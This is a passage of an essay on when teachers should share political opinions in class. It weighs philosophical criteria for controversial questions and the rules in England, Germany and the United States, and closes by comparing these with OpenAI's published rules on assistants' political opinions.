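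This is a good argument against judging a disclosure in isolation, but it also makes it harder to leave the decision to each teacher. In a strongly Democratic area, each teacher could reason that one small button does no harm, and together they would produce the school McAvoy warns about, so somebody has to consider all the buttons together. If the head allowed only the lone Trump supporter to wear one, for the sake of balance, the other teachers would reasonably complain of unequal treatment. A rule that applied to every button would be much easier to defend, even though it would also stop some harmless ones. The makers of a widely used AI assistant face a similar problem, since an opinion that seems harmless in one conversation may turn up in millions.

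### Mr Ford's two replies

In McAvoy's account, when Mr Ford hands the question about the rifle ban back to his class, he asks someone from each side to stand up and make the best argument for the view they disagree with.

In the other reply, he admits that he leans against the ban, for reasons that students have already given. He then uses the poll to ask those who agree with him whether lawmakers should follow the majority.

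Mr Ford's students are too well prepared to just adopt his opinion, so the choice depends on how each reply would affect the discussion. They have been talking to one another respectfully, and if he gives his opinion, they may start directing everything at him. But disclosing it might also revive the discussion by moving it from whether a ban would work to whether a majority should be able to limit a right in the Bill of Rights. McAvoy thinks Mr Ford could justify either reply.

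That seems right, although much of the second reply's appeal comes from the poll. Mr Ford could have read out the figures and asked the same question without taking a side. By giving his opinion, he lets the students see someone looking for weaknesses in his own position, which is what Warnock and Hare hoped disclosure would do. It also matters that he puts the hard question to those who agree with him. If he had asked only the supporters of the ban to defend themselves, he would have been using his opinion against half the class.

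Small changes to the case could change whether Mr Ford should disclose his view. If 25 students opposed the ban and one supported it, siding with the 25 would leave that student arguing against the whole room. If he agreed with the one student, disclosing his view might make it easier for that student to speak. Mr Ford can take this into account because he knows the class. An AI assistant may not know how old a user is, or whether the user has spent two weeks or two minutes on the subject.

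### What Brighouse does

Harry Brighouse teaches moral and political philosophy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and has trained himself not to disclose his views on politics or on the issues his students discuss. He said on Ethics and Education that students who disagree with him may disengage, and that those who agree may get lazy, thinking they must be right because the professor is on their side. He wants students to engage with the reasons for their own views as well as the reasons against them. He says some of them hold what he considers the right view for pretty bad reasons, and he doesn't think that's good enough.

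Two former students on the programme described courses taught by other professors that seem to support his view. Max Patterson, a conservative, took a course he loved in which the professor joked about Mussolini and Trump. Patterson didn't mind, but was sure some other students stopped paying attention. Avra Reddy, a liberal, took a course on protest poetry and soon realised anything vaguely liberal would earn a fair grade. When Reddy asked whether there was any conservative protest poetry, the professor had no answer.

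These stories fit Brighouse's two worries very well, but they are better evidence against one-sided teaching than against telling students what you think. Patterson's professor made a joke at one side's expense, and Reddy's had apparently never looked for poems from the other side. A teacher who practised committed impartiality would have avoided both.

Brighouse doesn't think every teacher should withhold their views, as he does. In his blog post he writes that withholding is usually better teaching "for most of us", and names the philosopher Jerry Cohen as an exception. On the podcast he gives another, Harvey Goldberg, who taught Marxist history at Wisconsin and was open about his own politics. Hundreds of people came to Goldberg's lectures, and Brighouse thinks the intellectual thrill depended on Goldberg embodying the views he taught. Weber objected to just this kind of partisan lecturing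 to a crowded hall, but many of Goldberg's listeners weren't enrolled in the course, so they had no grade to worry about and could leave whenever they liked.

Brighouse withholds his political opinions from students, but this doesn't make him distant. He tells students in his large lecture classes that he has had mental health problems, because some have thanked him for making it easier to be open about their own. He also argues with students. Reddy remembers a discussion in which both of them raised their voices while the first-year students watched in amazement.

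Laden, who co-directs the Center for Ethics and Education with him, has chosen differently. He says that his attention is limited while teaching, and he would rather focus on whether students are listening to one another than on whether his last remark revealed his politics. He also wants to be authentic with them. Both philosophers agree that a teacher should avoid sounding contemptuous of a position that a student might hold. That is probably better advice than any general rule on disclosure, since the professor who joked about Trump could have alienated students without saying how he or she voted.

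### Biased judges

If teachers decide for themselves when to disclose their opinions, a biased teacher will decide in a biased way, perhaps sincerely. Journell worked with a civics teacher who was adamant that he stayed neutral in class, though he put up campaign signs on his lawn and had recently run for local office as a Democrat. Journell watched his lessons and found a liberal bias in them. A teacher like this could weigh the context, the evidence and the aims carefully and still repeatedly conclude that his own side needed a little more support.

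McAvoy and Hess answer that teachers have an obligation to reflect on their practice. Reflection helps with carelessness, but it helps less with bias, which an outsider is more likely to notice than the teacher who has it. Stenhouse's teachers could partly remedy this by going through tapes of their lessons with colleagues. Teachers can also ask themselves whether they would approve if a colleague with the opposite politics did the same thing. Ms Vakil, for example, could imagine a Trump button on a colleague's jacket.

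A better reply is that a rule of silence doesn't solve the problem either. Journell's civics teacher was already trying to follow one. A teacher still has to choose the readings, decide which student speaks next and respond when a student says something inflammatory, and no rule about disclosure covers those choices.

Even so, this reply overlooks that rules are easier to enforce. A parent or head teacher can find out fairly easily whether a teacher told a class how to vote, but it's hard to show that a teacher used poor judgement, particularly if the teacher can always appeal to the needs of that class on that day. Schools could reasonably keep a firm rule for candidates and parties, where a breach is easy to spot, and leave teachers more discretion over issues like the rifle ban.

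However, discretion over when to give an opinion is of little use to a teacher who doesn't realise she is giving one. Ms Wishner never considered whether to disclose her view of Obama's economic record, because she took it for a fact. She needed a way to tell open questions from settled ones before she could judge whether to share her opinion.

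## The case for letting the state of the evidence decide

Figures could have shown Ms Wishner's class that output had grown under Obama, but not that the economy had "improved". Many philosophers of education think teachers should steer students towards an answer when evidence and argument settle the question, and otherwise leave students to reach their own conclusions.

Under this rule, all that matters is how well evidence and argument support a claim, whatever the school or subject. Tillson contrasts the rule with two other views. On one view, a faith school may teach a religious claim as true but other schools may not. On the other, teachers may pass on whatever scientists have shown but only those moral views that the community shares.

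On open questions, the rule bars teachers from steering students toward a view but not from stating their own. Michael Hand, its best-known defender, therefore gives teachers more freedom to share their views on these questions than Stenhouse did. But the rule requires more of teachers on settled questions, where a teacher who stays neutral to the end has failed to teach the answer.

### Three tests for a controversial question

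To follow the rule, teachers need a test for which questions are open, or "controversial", as philosophers of education usually call them. OpenAI's rules for its models also sort questions into types, so the choice of test matters for assistants too.

Under the *behavioural criterion*, a question is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, credits it to Charles Bailey, who saw controversy as a social fact that can occur in any area of knowledge. A teacher can apply this test by looking at an opinion poll, without working out who is right.

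Under the *political criterion*, a question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy don't settle it. Citizens can share these values, such as freedom, equality and fair cooperation, whatever their religion or philosophy. Petrovic has defended a version of this test. It treats racial equality as settled, since nobody can reject it and still regard all citizens as equals, but leaves the existence of God open.

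In 1981, the British philosopher Robert Dearden proposed the *epistemic criterion*, under which a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason", regardless of how many people hold them.

### Dearden's argument and Hand's repair

Dearden started from a flaw in the behavioural criterion. If disagreement were enough, people could make any question controversial, even the shape of the Earth, by contradicting the accepted answer, however little they knew about it. Dearden concluded that a disagreement counts only if a reasonable person could take either side. By "reason" he meant the knowledge, standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far, so a question can be open in one century and settled in the next.

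This shows that counting heads gives odd results, but it doesn't explain why teachers should mind. A supporter of Bailey could reply that a debate about the shape of the Earth is harmless and might even be instructive. In his 2008 article *What Should We Teach as Controversial?*, Hand filled the gap with a claim about what education is for. His argument, which Tillson pieces together from this and an earlier article, is roughly this:

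1. The central aim of education is to make students able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. Rational people base their beliefs on evidence and argument.
3. If teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, students will learn that agreement is what justifies a belief.
4. If teachers try to make students believe an answer that the evidence leaves open, they have to rely on something other than reasons.
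5. So teachers should steer students towards an answer when reason settles the question, and only then.

The argument depends on both the warning about neutrality and the warning about persuasion. A teacher who followed only the warning about neutrality could still use lessons to persuade students of their own view on capital punishment, and one who followed only the warning about persuasion could present evolution as one theory among several.

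Hand's account of indoctrination supports the warning about persuasion. Hand writes that to indoctrinate people is to get them to hold beliefs on some basis other than relevant evidence and argument. A teacher who shows pupils why cheating is wrong does the opposite. But inconclusive arguments won't reliably bring a whole class to the same answer, so a teacher who wants everyone to agree has to add pressure or charm.

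Critics have attacked both warnings. Warnick and Smith describe a maths teacher who sets a problem without giving the answer, and a teacher who leaves the class with a historical question as "something to think about". In both cases, students realise that the teacher wants them to find the answer, and don't decide that there is none. Tillson agrees and adds an objection about persuasion. Hand accepts that reasonable people can look at the ambiguous evidence about religion and become believers. If so, a teacher could pass on the reasoning that persuaded those people, and a student who found it convincing would believe for a reason.

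The maths example is a weaker objection than it seems, because students already know that maths problems have answers but may not know this about a topic that adults around them are arguing over. If a teacher ran a balanced debate on whether vaccines cause autism and left it unresolved, some students would probably think that doctors are divided. Tillson's objection is stronger, and it suggests that "indoctrination" is the wrong word for some of what Hand forbids. But a teacher who presents only one side's reasoning when the other side has an equally reasonable case still gives students poor training in weighing evidence.

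Hand still defends the criterion. He wrote *Revisited* (2025) for the 75th anniversary issue of *Educational Theory*, which came out in February 2026. The essay restates the 2008 argument, surveys the objections to it and argues against one of them at greatest length.

### Whether public values should decide

Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, presents and then attacks a serious argument for the political criterion, made by the philosophers Matthew Clayton and David Stevens. Clayton and Stevens point out that citizens pay for state schools through taxes and that the government runs them by law. They think a government shouldn't make people serve aims they could reasonably reject, and they count people as reasonable if they accept freedom, equality and fair cooperation. They conclude that a state school shouldn't teach that a religion is false, even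 if there are excellent arguments against that religion.

According to Cooling (2012), in *What is a controversial issue?*, Hand objects that the political criterion, like the behavioural one, gives too little weight to reasons. Decisive arguments might support a moral claim that doesn't follow from the values of a liberal state. Teachers who used the political criterion would still have to present that claim as an open question, and pupils would again learn that other people's acceptance of a belief matters more than the evidence for it.

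Tillson adds that the political criterion conflicts with its own purpose. Clayton and Stevens want people to choose their own goals, but people can't do this properly if they don't know the relevant facts. Tillson gives the example of an Arthur C. Clarke story in which Tibetan monks set out to list all the names of God because they believe the universe exists for this purpose. If they were wrong, they might well want somebody to tell them before they spent their lives on it.

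Tillson also argues that governments can't avoid taking sides. Suppose reasonable citizens disagree about whether a cheap supplement makes medical treatment more effective. A government that wants to know whether children will suffer from getting this wrong has to form its own view of whether the supplement works.

These replies are convincing about supplements but less so about morality. A government can test a supplement, but members of a majority may feel sure of their moral opinions only because everyone they know agrees. The political criterion protects minorities from having the majority's morality taught to their children as proven. Hand's criterion gives them the same protection only if the people in charge of schools can tell a decisive moral argument from a popular one.

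### Soft-directive teaching

Warnick and Smith's alternative is soft-directive teaching, in which teachers say which position they find most reasonable and why, then ask students to think carefully about how it might be wrong. The teacher endorses a position openly but puts little pressure on students to accept it. A biology teacher could teach evolution this way, and Mr Ford came close with the rifle ban when he admitted which way he leaned and looked for problems with his own side.

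They recommend this partly because they distrust teachers encouraging students to accept a conclusion. Decisive evidence should persuade students without the teacher's help. Students who also need encouragement are believing the conclusion because the teacher told them to, and few teachers are authorities on the subject.

Tillson replies that people often have good reason to believe what they are told. Most people who know that Everest is higher than K2 have measured neither, and a teacher who read this in a reliable encyclopaedia can pass it on. Strong evidence also does not always persuade people without help. Many people reject evolution or think vaccines cause autism, because few of them have the training to assess the research.

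Tillson also worries that if a teacher says "this seems the most reasonable view, but we might be wrong" both about whether dinosaurs existed and whether an asteroid killed them, students may end up equally confident of both. That is a good objection to using one tone for everything, but soft-directive teachers can vary theirs. They could say that nobody who has looked at the fossils doubts that dinosaurs existed, and that the asteroid is the leading explanation of how they died out.

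Tillson comes close to this in a 2023 article, arguing that teachers should encourage students to be as confident of a claim as the evidence warrants. Teachers should "promote" well-supported claims, "demote" badly supported ones, and "float" rival theories when nobody can say how likely each is. This is better than sorting all questions into two groups, because a teacher who thinks the evidence favours one side by about three to one can say so without calling the question settled or pretending that the sides are equal.

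### Directing the inquiry and not the conclusion

In *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, Gregory (2014) argues that teachers should stop trying to persuade students. He argues that all the usual methods of directive teaching, including steering and soft-directive teaching, hinder rational persuasion and may even defeat it. He instead favors *procedurally directive* teaching, in which the teacher insists on good methods of inquiry, such as giving reasons and testing them, and leaves the conclusion to the students.

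Gregory's example is same-sex marriage. Scholars disagree about how to frame it. Some treat it as a question about what makes a good life, and others ask whether the state should take a position on that at all. It can also be framed as a matter of civil rights. Gregory wants students to discuss which framing is best, instead of having the teacher choose for them.

This resembles Stenhouse's neutral chair. One advantage, which his critics on race would not have expected, is that a teacher who insists on reasons can make a bigoted argument very hard to defend without announcing that it is wrong. But a good procedure leads to good conclusions only if students know enough to use it. Tillson writes that if a classroom discussion casts doubt on special relativity, the likely explanation is that the theory is too difficult for the students. Students can examine most of the arguments about same-sex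 marriage for themselves, but they can't re-examine the temperature records behind climate science, so a teacher who left that conclusion to them would be asking them to guess.

### Mistakes that do harm

Tillson rejects Hand's arguments and offers a different one for a narrower rule. In his example, only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns that he has lung cancer, probably caused by smoking, and protests that nobody told him. "You never asked," says the doctor. Most people would think the doctors had done something wrong. Tillson calls a claim *momentous* if people are likely to suffer badly for being wrong about it, and in 2017 he defended the epistemic criterion only for claims of this kind. Under this rule, a biology teacher should make sure that students know the effects of binge drinking, but a literature teacher needn't make sure that they know who the villain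 was in a detective story.

This gives teachers more freedom, because they can use low-stakes questions purely as practice in reasoning. It also justifies directive teaching better than Hand's argument does, because it doesn't depend on what students would infer from a teacher's silence.

But teachers can't work out which questions are settled from how much harm an error would do. People who disagree about whether a claim is true will usually disagree about whether it is momentous. Someone who thinks that humans are not warming the climate will say that the harmful mistake is to believe that they are. Tillson acknowledges that judging how harmful an error would be includes judging what is true. Teachers can use his narrower rule to choose which settled questions to spend time on, but only after somebody has worked out which questions are settled.

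### Religion and fairness

Hand first defended Dearden's epistemic criterion in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007). He argued that the moral objections to homosexual acts are rationally indefensible, so teachers shouldn't present the morality of those acts as controversial. Some of those objections rely on the authority of scripture, and Cooling reports that Hand rules them out as unreasonable. Cooling thinks this shows that the criterion relies too much on reason to decide such matters and neglects fairness to people who reason differently. He proposes a *diversity criterion* instead. In a later reply, *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), Cooling says that Hand misunderstood his intention.

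A defender of Hand can say that fairness to a pupil doesn't require a teacher to call the pupil's argument good. The teacher can let a religious pupil explain their belief, make sure nobody mocks it, and accurately describe what the religion teaches. Hand's criterion also leaves many religious questions open, since he thinks reasonable people disagree about them.

That last point raises some difficulty for Hand, however. If it can be reasonable to believe that God exists and speaks through scripture, it's not obvious why taking moral guidance from it must be unreasonable. Hand could answer that someone who believes in God may still be far from knowing which passages are commands and whether they still apply. That may well be right, but showing it takes a good deal of argument, and a devout pupil could follow all of it and still reasonably disagree.

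As a compromise, Adam Laats and Harvey Siegel suggest that science teachers should aim for students to understand evolution and why the evidence makes it the best theory available, without also aiming for them to believe it. Tillson objects that teachers do want students to form beliefs about science. Nobody would be content if students understood the ancient theory of the four humours and then started drawing blood to treat illnesses. But he concedes that the compromise may be sensible where parents would otherwise take their children out of public schools.

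### Settled rules and open cases

The epistemic criterion is hardest to apply to morality. In *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, Hand describes the difficulty as a clash between three claims that all seem plausible: moral education aims to get children to accept moral standards and believe they are justified, reasonable people disagree about morality, and teaching a standard as justified when reasonable people disagree about it looks like indoctrination.

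Hand responds that the disagreement doesn't extend to everything. People who live together need some rules to prevent conflict and keep up cooperation, and he thinks this gives everyone a decisive reason to accept basic prohibitions such as the one on stealing. He wants teachers to be able to steer pupils towards these conclusions in a *community of inquiry*, a lesson in which the teacher guides pupils as they discuss and work through a philosophical question together.

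In *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, Sowey and Lockrobin accept that steering need not be indoctrination. But they argue, from their experience of running such discussions, that pupils who agree on a rule can still disagree about what it means and when it applies. In an American high-school history class, students discussed a former slave who had taken his master's horse to escape. Saloul called it justified stealing. James explained that the man saw the horse as a sort of payment for thirty years of work. Rio said it was definitely stealing and free people should obey the law. All three could accept that stealing is wrong. A teacher intent on establishing that rule might have left them thinking that the man either did wrong or didn't steal, and would have lost Saloul's view that he stole and was right to.

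Sowey and Lockrobin also find it curious that Hand counts "do not kill" as settled and "do not eat meat" as controversial, since killing animals is killing. Hand can reply that the two questions need separate answers. This seems correct, but it means that few moral questions in politics count as settled under the epistemic criterion. Political parties rarely disagree about whether killing or stealing is wrong in general. They disagree about abortion, war and taxation, where both sides accept the rule but dispute how it applies.

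### Warming, wages and executions

The three tests often agree, and the cases where they don't show what is at stake in choosing between them.

| Question | Behavioural criterion | Political criterion | Epistemic criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans warming the climate? | Controversial | Controversial, if taken literally | Settled: they are |
| Does a higher minimum wage cut employment? | Controversial | Controversial, if taken literally | Controversial as a general question |
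| Is capital punishment wrong? | Controversial in the United States | Depends on the country's public values | Controversial |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that humans have unequivocally warmed the climate, but plenty of people still deny it, so the question is controversial under the behavioural criterion. It seems to be controversial under the political criterion too, because no facts about carbon dioxide follow from freedom or equality. Tillson quotes Clayton and Stevens as accepting that most scientific findings "cannot command the universal assent of reasonable people". Supporters of the political criterion can avoid this result by applying it only to questions of value and letting scientists settle the facts, but then they are using the epistemic criterion for the facts. Who should pay for cutting emissions remains an open question under every criterion.

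Experts, like the public, disagree about the minimum wage. After New Jersey raised its minimum in 1992, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with those in neighboring Pennsylvania and found no loss of jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records from restaurants in the same two states and found that employment had fallen. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog describes the philosopher Emily Robertson's distinction between disputes in which experts disagree among themselves and disputes in which experts broadly agree but much of the public doesn't. The minimum wage dispute is the first kind and the climate dispute is the second, but a teacher who looked only at opinion polls would treat them alike.

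Under all three tests, teachers should not steer students to a general answer on the minimum wage, but only the epistemic criterion helps with narrower claims. A minimum of twice what most local workers earn would almost certainly eliminate jobs, while a small rise from a low level might eliminate very few. So a teacher can correct a student who says that a minimum wage never eliminates jobs, or that it always eliminates many.

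Capital punishment shows the weakness of the political criterion. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids executions, whereas the US Constitution mentions capital crimes and the Supreme Court allows states to carry out death sentences. So a teacher in Berlin could treat the question as settled but a teacher in Texas could not, although the moral arguments are the same in both places. The question looks open in both places by the epistemic criterion. Some people think the worst murderers deserve to die, others that no state should risk executing an innocent person, and neither position is contrary to reason. But a committed abolitionist may think the arguments against execution are decisive, and the only way to check is to go through the arguments.

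### Judging what is settled

Sowey and Lockrobin expect teachers to get that checking wrong often. Teachers usually work alone, without colleagues to correct them, and like everyone else they find arguments more convincing when they already agree with the conclusion. Sowey and Lockrobin also cite research suggesting that more sophisticated thinkers are, if anything, worse at noticing their own biases. Hand (2020), in *Directing moral inquiry*, denies that the task is unreasonably demanding. Standley (2025), in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, argues that teachers have special duties about how they form beliefs. They may well have such duties, but teachers who take them seriously can still be wrong about questions such as capital punishment.

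On factual questions, teachers can follow the consensus of the relevant experts, as Tillson advises, instead of relying on their own judgement. Ms Wishner could have looked up what economists of different political views said about wages and growth. Moral questions have no equivalent of the climate panel. Bertucio goes further and argues that people now debate morality from such different starting points that they lack the shared knowledge Dearden's test requires. Whoever has the most power then decides what counts as reasonable, and the epistemic criterion turns into the behavioural one. This is too pessimistic about cheating and promise-keeping, but it's a fair warning about abortion. Sprod (2020), in *Direction in a community of ethical inquiry*, makes the milder criticism that Hand's sharp lines between justified, controversial and unjustified standards don't hold up.

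Which questions count as settled also changes over time. When Darwin published his theory of evolution, experts were divided. Tillson suggests that Darwin may already have known it was true, but a schoolteacher at the time had no good way to tell that Darwin was right and his critics were wrong. Decades later the experts agreed, and teachers could reasonably teach evolution as fact.

Diana Hess calls a question "tipping" when it is moving from open to settled, or back. Same-sex marriage was tipping while she and McAvoy were studying high-school classes. Bertucio reports that several of the teachers wanted to treat the question as closed because they saw opposition to same-sex marriage as morally equivalent to racism. To opponents, calling the question closed was just another way of arguing for same-sex marriage. Meanwhile, voters in some states were deciding whether to define marriage in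 their constitutions.

In such cases, Hess and McAvoy ask whether an issue is *politically authentic*. If it is on ballots, before courts or legislatures, or in party platforms, they would have teachers present it as open, because students need to be ready for the decisions that citizens are making. They also ask how to teach real controversies in a classroom that is fair and welcoming to every student, as explained by Jordan (2021), a teacher who blogged about their chapter. A gay student, for example, may find it painful to hear classmates debate whether he should be allowed to marry.

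Tillson replies that teachers can discuss a ballot measure with their class even if they think one side is plainly right, and can help students see why over time. This is true, but it doesn't tell a teacher what to do when she can't be sure that her side is plainly right. The politically authentic test is easier to apply, since anyone can find out what is on the ballot. But under that test, legislators could reopen the question of whether humans are warming the climate just by introducing a bill that denied it. The Supreme Court did something like the reverse in 2015, when it closed a question by legalising same-sex marriage throughout the United States, although the moral arguments were no better or worse than the day before.

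A question also isn't settled just because people stop arguing about it. Petrovic describes work by Richard Hartsell and Susan Harden on the resegregation of American schools and on ability grouping, the practice of teaching stronger and weaker pupils separately. Both once caused fierce arguments that have since died down, which Hartsell and Harden consider a step backwards.

When it is unclear whether a question is settled, it is usually better for teachers to treat it as open and explain why people disagree about its status. If the question is in fact settled, students still hear the evidence for the right answer and may find it persuasive. But teachers who treat an open question as settled use their authority to lead students to a conclusion that may be false. A company can make the same mistake when it decides what an AI assistant treats as settled. The exception is when a wrong answer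 could soon harm students, such as on whether to take a drug that most doctors consider dangerous. Teachers should then warn them even if a few experts still disagree.

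## What written rules require of teachers and of AI assistants

Few teachers are free to choose between Stenhouse's neutral chair and Kelly's committed impartiality, because a law, an employer or a professional body already limits their options. AI companies write comparable rules for their assistants. A rule could stop Mr Ford from telling his class that he leans against the rifle ban, arguing for that view, covering only one side of the debate, or discussing guns at all. People often say a rule requires "neutrality" when it forbids only one or two of these.

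### England: promotion and balance

Section 406 of the Education Act 1996 requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up. This second duty covers lessons and any other activities the school organises, and section 407 still had this wording in July 2026. Both sections apply to state-maintained schools, and regulations from 2014 impose equivalent duties on academies and independent schools.

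Neither section mentions a teacher's own opinion, so whether a teacher may share one largely depends on what counts as promotion. The leading case, from 2007, concerned Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which the government had sent to secondary schools in a pack with four short films and a link to guidance for teachers. The claimant, a school governor named Stewart Dimmock, argued that this breached both sections, according to a law report in the New Law Journal. The judge agreed that the film was partisan but held that a school could show it without promoting its views, as long as teachers put its claims in context.

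The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) explains the law to schools. Promoting a view means encouraging pupils to support or adopt it. A teacher can do this openly, by urging pupils to back a party, or subtly, by presenting a partisan view as undisputed fact. Ms Wishner's aside about the economy would probably count as promotion, even though she never stated an opinion.

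Mr Ford's admission probably would not. The department writes that there is "no blanket prohibition" on teachers giving their own views on political issues they teach. It says they should generally avoid it unless they are confident that it won't amount to promotion, because pupils tend to trust teachers and give their opinions extra weight. Stenhouse had the same worry. Teachers who do share a view should not present it as fact, and should point out that there are opposing views, which is very close to McAvoy's definition of sharing. Schools can still adopt a stricter policy, and separate professional standards forbid teachers to express personal beliefs in ways that exploit pupils' vulnerability.

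The duty of balance also doesn't require teachers to give each view equal time or protect it from criticism. In a lesson on whether Britain should intervene in a foreign crisis, they can just outline the main arguments for and against. But they shouldn't present several versions of the case for intervention as a range of views. In a lesson on party manifestos, they can test the parties' claims against economic research and correct pupils' factual mistakes, as long as they don't steer the class towards a single conclusion.

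To decide which issues need balance, the department in effect combines the three tests for a controversial question. On climate change it follows the evidence, so schools can teach the science without giving time to people who deny it, but they must treat the choice of solutions as political. On racism it follows public values, so schools should teach that racism is unacceptable but treat proposals such as cutting police funding as partisan. Elsewhere it looks at whether people disagree. An issue can be political even when the main parties agree on it, if the public is divided. Capital punishment seems to fit this description in Britain, so a teacher in England would have to teach it in a balanced way even though no major party proposes to bring it back. When schools can't tell whether a topic is political, the department advises them not to promote a view.

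These rules have been stable. The Department for Education last updated the guidance in March 2025. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether the government had recently assessed it, the education minister Georgia Gould called it "clear and comprehensive" (Parallel Parliament, *Schools*, 2026). A month later she gave a similar reply to a question about political campaigning by teachers that referred to the government's plan to let 16-year-olds vote (Parallel Parliament, *Teachers*, 2026). But the guidance doesn't apply everywhere 16-year-olds are taught, because it excludes further education colleges and 16-to-19 academies. It also excludes universities.

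### Germany: what is controversial must appear controversial

Germany's best-known rule began as the minutes of a meeting. In November 1976 the civic education agency of Baden-Württemberg invited educators from rival political camps to Beutelsbach, a village near Stuttgart, after years of fighting over what schools should teach about politics. They didn't vote on a text. One participant, Hans-Georg Wehling, wrote down what they seemed to agree on, and his summary became known as the Beutelsbach Consensus. It has three principles:

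- Teachers must not overwhelm pupils with desirable opinions and so prevent them from forming their own judgement.
- Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in the classroom.
- Pupils must learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways of influencing it.

None of these forbids a teacher from disclosing a view. Wehling thought a teacher's personal opinions mattered fairly little once the class was also hearing opposing ones. He also suggested that teachers might need to correct an imbalance by introducing views their pupils wouldn't hear at home. Mr Ford could therefore say which way he leaned, but he would let his pupils down if he left out a serious argument for the ban.

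The consensus is not a statute, but education authorities across Germany have built it into their guidance. Politicians have disputed what it requires. In 2018 the Hamburg branch of Alternative für Deutschland, a right-wing populist party, set up a website where people could report teachers who it thought had broken a duty of neutrality. Critics replied, correctly according to the text, that the consensus requires teachers to present controversy fairly and has never required them to be neutral.

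The second principle is harder to apply when scholars and politicians disagree. Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but some German politicians deny it. If teachers had to present a question as controversial whenever politicians disputed it in parliament, the principle would have the same weakness as Hess and McAvoy's test of political authenticity.

### The United States: the employer decides

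The American case closest to Mr Ford's concerns a single answer that Deborah Mayer, an elementary school teacher in Indiana, gave during a current-events lesson in January 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. A pupil asked whether she ever took part in political demonstrations. Mayer replied that she had honked her car horn when she passed a protester's "Honk for Peace" sign, and added that people should look for peaceful solutions before going to war. Parents complained, and the school district didn't renew her contract.

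Mayer sued, arguing that the district had punished her for speech that the First Amendment protects. In *Mayer v. Monroe County Community School Corporation* (2007), a federal appeals court assumed that she had lost her job because of her answer and still ruled against her. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a school district pays teachers to speak, so it can decide what they say in lessons. He also pointed out that children have to attend school, so they can't avoid hearing a teacher's opinions.

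This ruling lets employers forbid disclosure and advocacy, but it forbids nothing itself. A district in Indiana could permit Mr Ford's answer, ban it, or tell him to drop the unit on guns. The judgment binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but another appeals court reached a similar result in an Ohio case in 2010. Teachers keep much more freedom as citizens outside class, where Mayer could have honked to support protesters.

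Since 2021 roughly 20 states have restricted, in varying ways, how schools teach about race, sex or current politics. Texas law requires teachers who choose to discuss a current controversy to explore it "objectively and in a manner free from political bias". The law doesn't explicitly mention personal opinions, but a cautious teacher would probably withhold them. Because discussion is optional, the easiest way to comply is to skip the topic. An earlier version of the law called for teachers to explore such issues from contending perspectives. A school administrator in Southlake applied this rule for open questions to a settled one, telling teachers that if they had a book about the Holocaust, they should also offer one with an opposing perspective. The superintendent apologised after NBC News published a recording of the remarks in October 2021.

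Florida's 2022 law lists particular ideas that teachers must not endorse, including the idea that people bear responsibility for what others of their race did in the past. Schools can still discuss these ideas objectively. A teacher may not advocate a listed idea or even express agreement with it, but may say it is wrong, so the law restricts only one side's opinions.

Courts have ruled differently on laws like these. A federal judge blocked the part of Florida's law that covers universities in November 2022, and another struck down New Hampshire's law in May 2024 because teachers couldn't tell what it prohibited. But in July 2025 a federal appeals court lifted an order against Arkansas's ban on "indoctrination", reasoning that pupils have no constitutional right to make a state teach particular material. Because the courts decided different legal questions, a teacher can't infer from one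 state's case what another state allows.

President Trump's executive order of 29 January 2025, *Ending Radical Indoctrination in K-12 Schooling*, instructed federal agencies to plan how to withhold federal money from schools that promote what it calls "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology". It also promotes "patriotic education", including a "unifying, inspiring, and ennobling" account of the country's founding. A district that feared for its funding might well restrict its teachers, but the order is not addressed to teachers and has no rule on whether Mr Ford may give his view of a rifle ban. It discourages some contested views and encourages others, so it does not aim at balance.

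Many universities, by contrast, have adopted a 1940 statement by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges. Under the statement, teachers are free to discuss their subject in class but should not introduce unrelated controversial material. In 1970 the AAUP explained that it did not want to discourage controversy, only to stop teachers from persistently bringing in irrelevant material. In 2007 it added that professors indoctrinate students when they insist dogmatically on a contested claim and refuse to let students challenge it.

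So a law professor could argue in a constitutional law seminar that the rifle ban is a bad idea, provided that students could argue back. A chemistry professor who kept making that argument in class would breach the 1940 statement. Some states have written the relevance test into law. In Indiana, for example, a 2024 law requires public universities deciding on tenure to consider whether a professor is likely to subject students to political views unrelated to the course.

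### OpenAI's default: explain the dispute and take no side

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, and the version of 27 October 2025 sets out the political rules in detail. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and honesty about what a model can do. The notes list no change to the rules on opinions, but both revisions included minor edits that the notes don't itemise.

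OpenAI's basic rule is that the assistant must never steer a user, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI says steering can include selective emphasis, leaving out some viewpoints, concealing relevant facts and refusing to engage with controversial topics. The rule is therefore broader than a ban on stating opinions, and an assistant that never disclosed a view would still break it if it always put the best arguments against gun control first. OpenAI's reason is that forming opinions is central to people's autonomy, which was also Stenhouse's reason for the neutral chair.

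The assistant's next step depends on the type of question. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, it should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, it can chat. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". The example about raising taxes on the wealthy applies this same approach, withholding, to an ordinary policy question.

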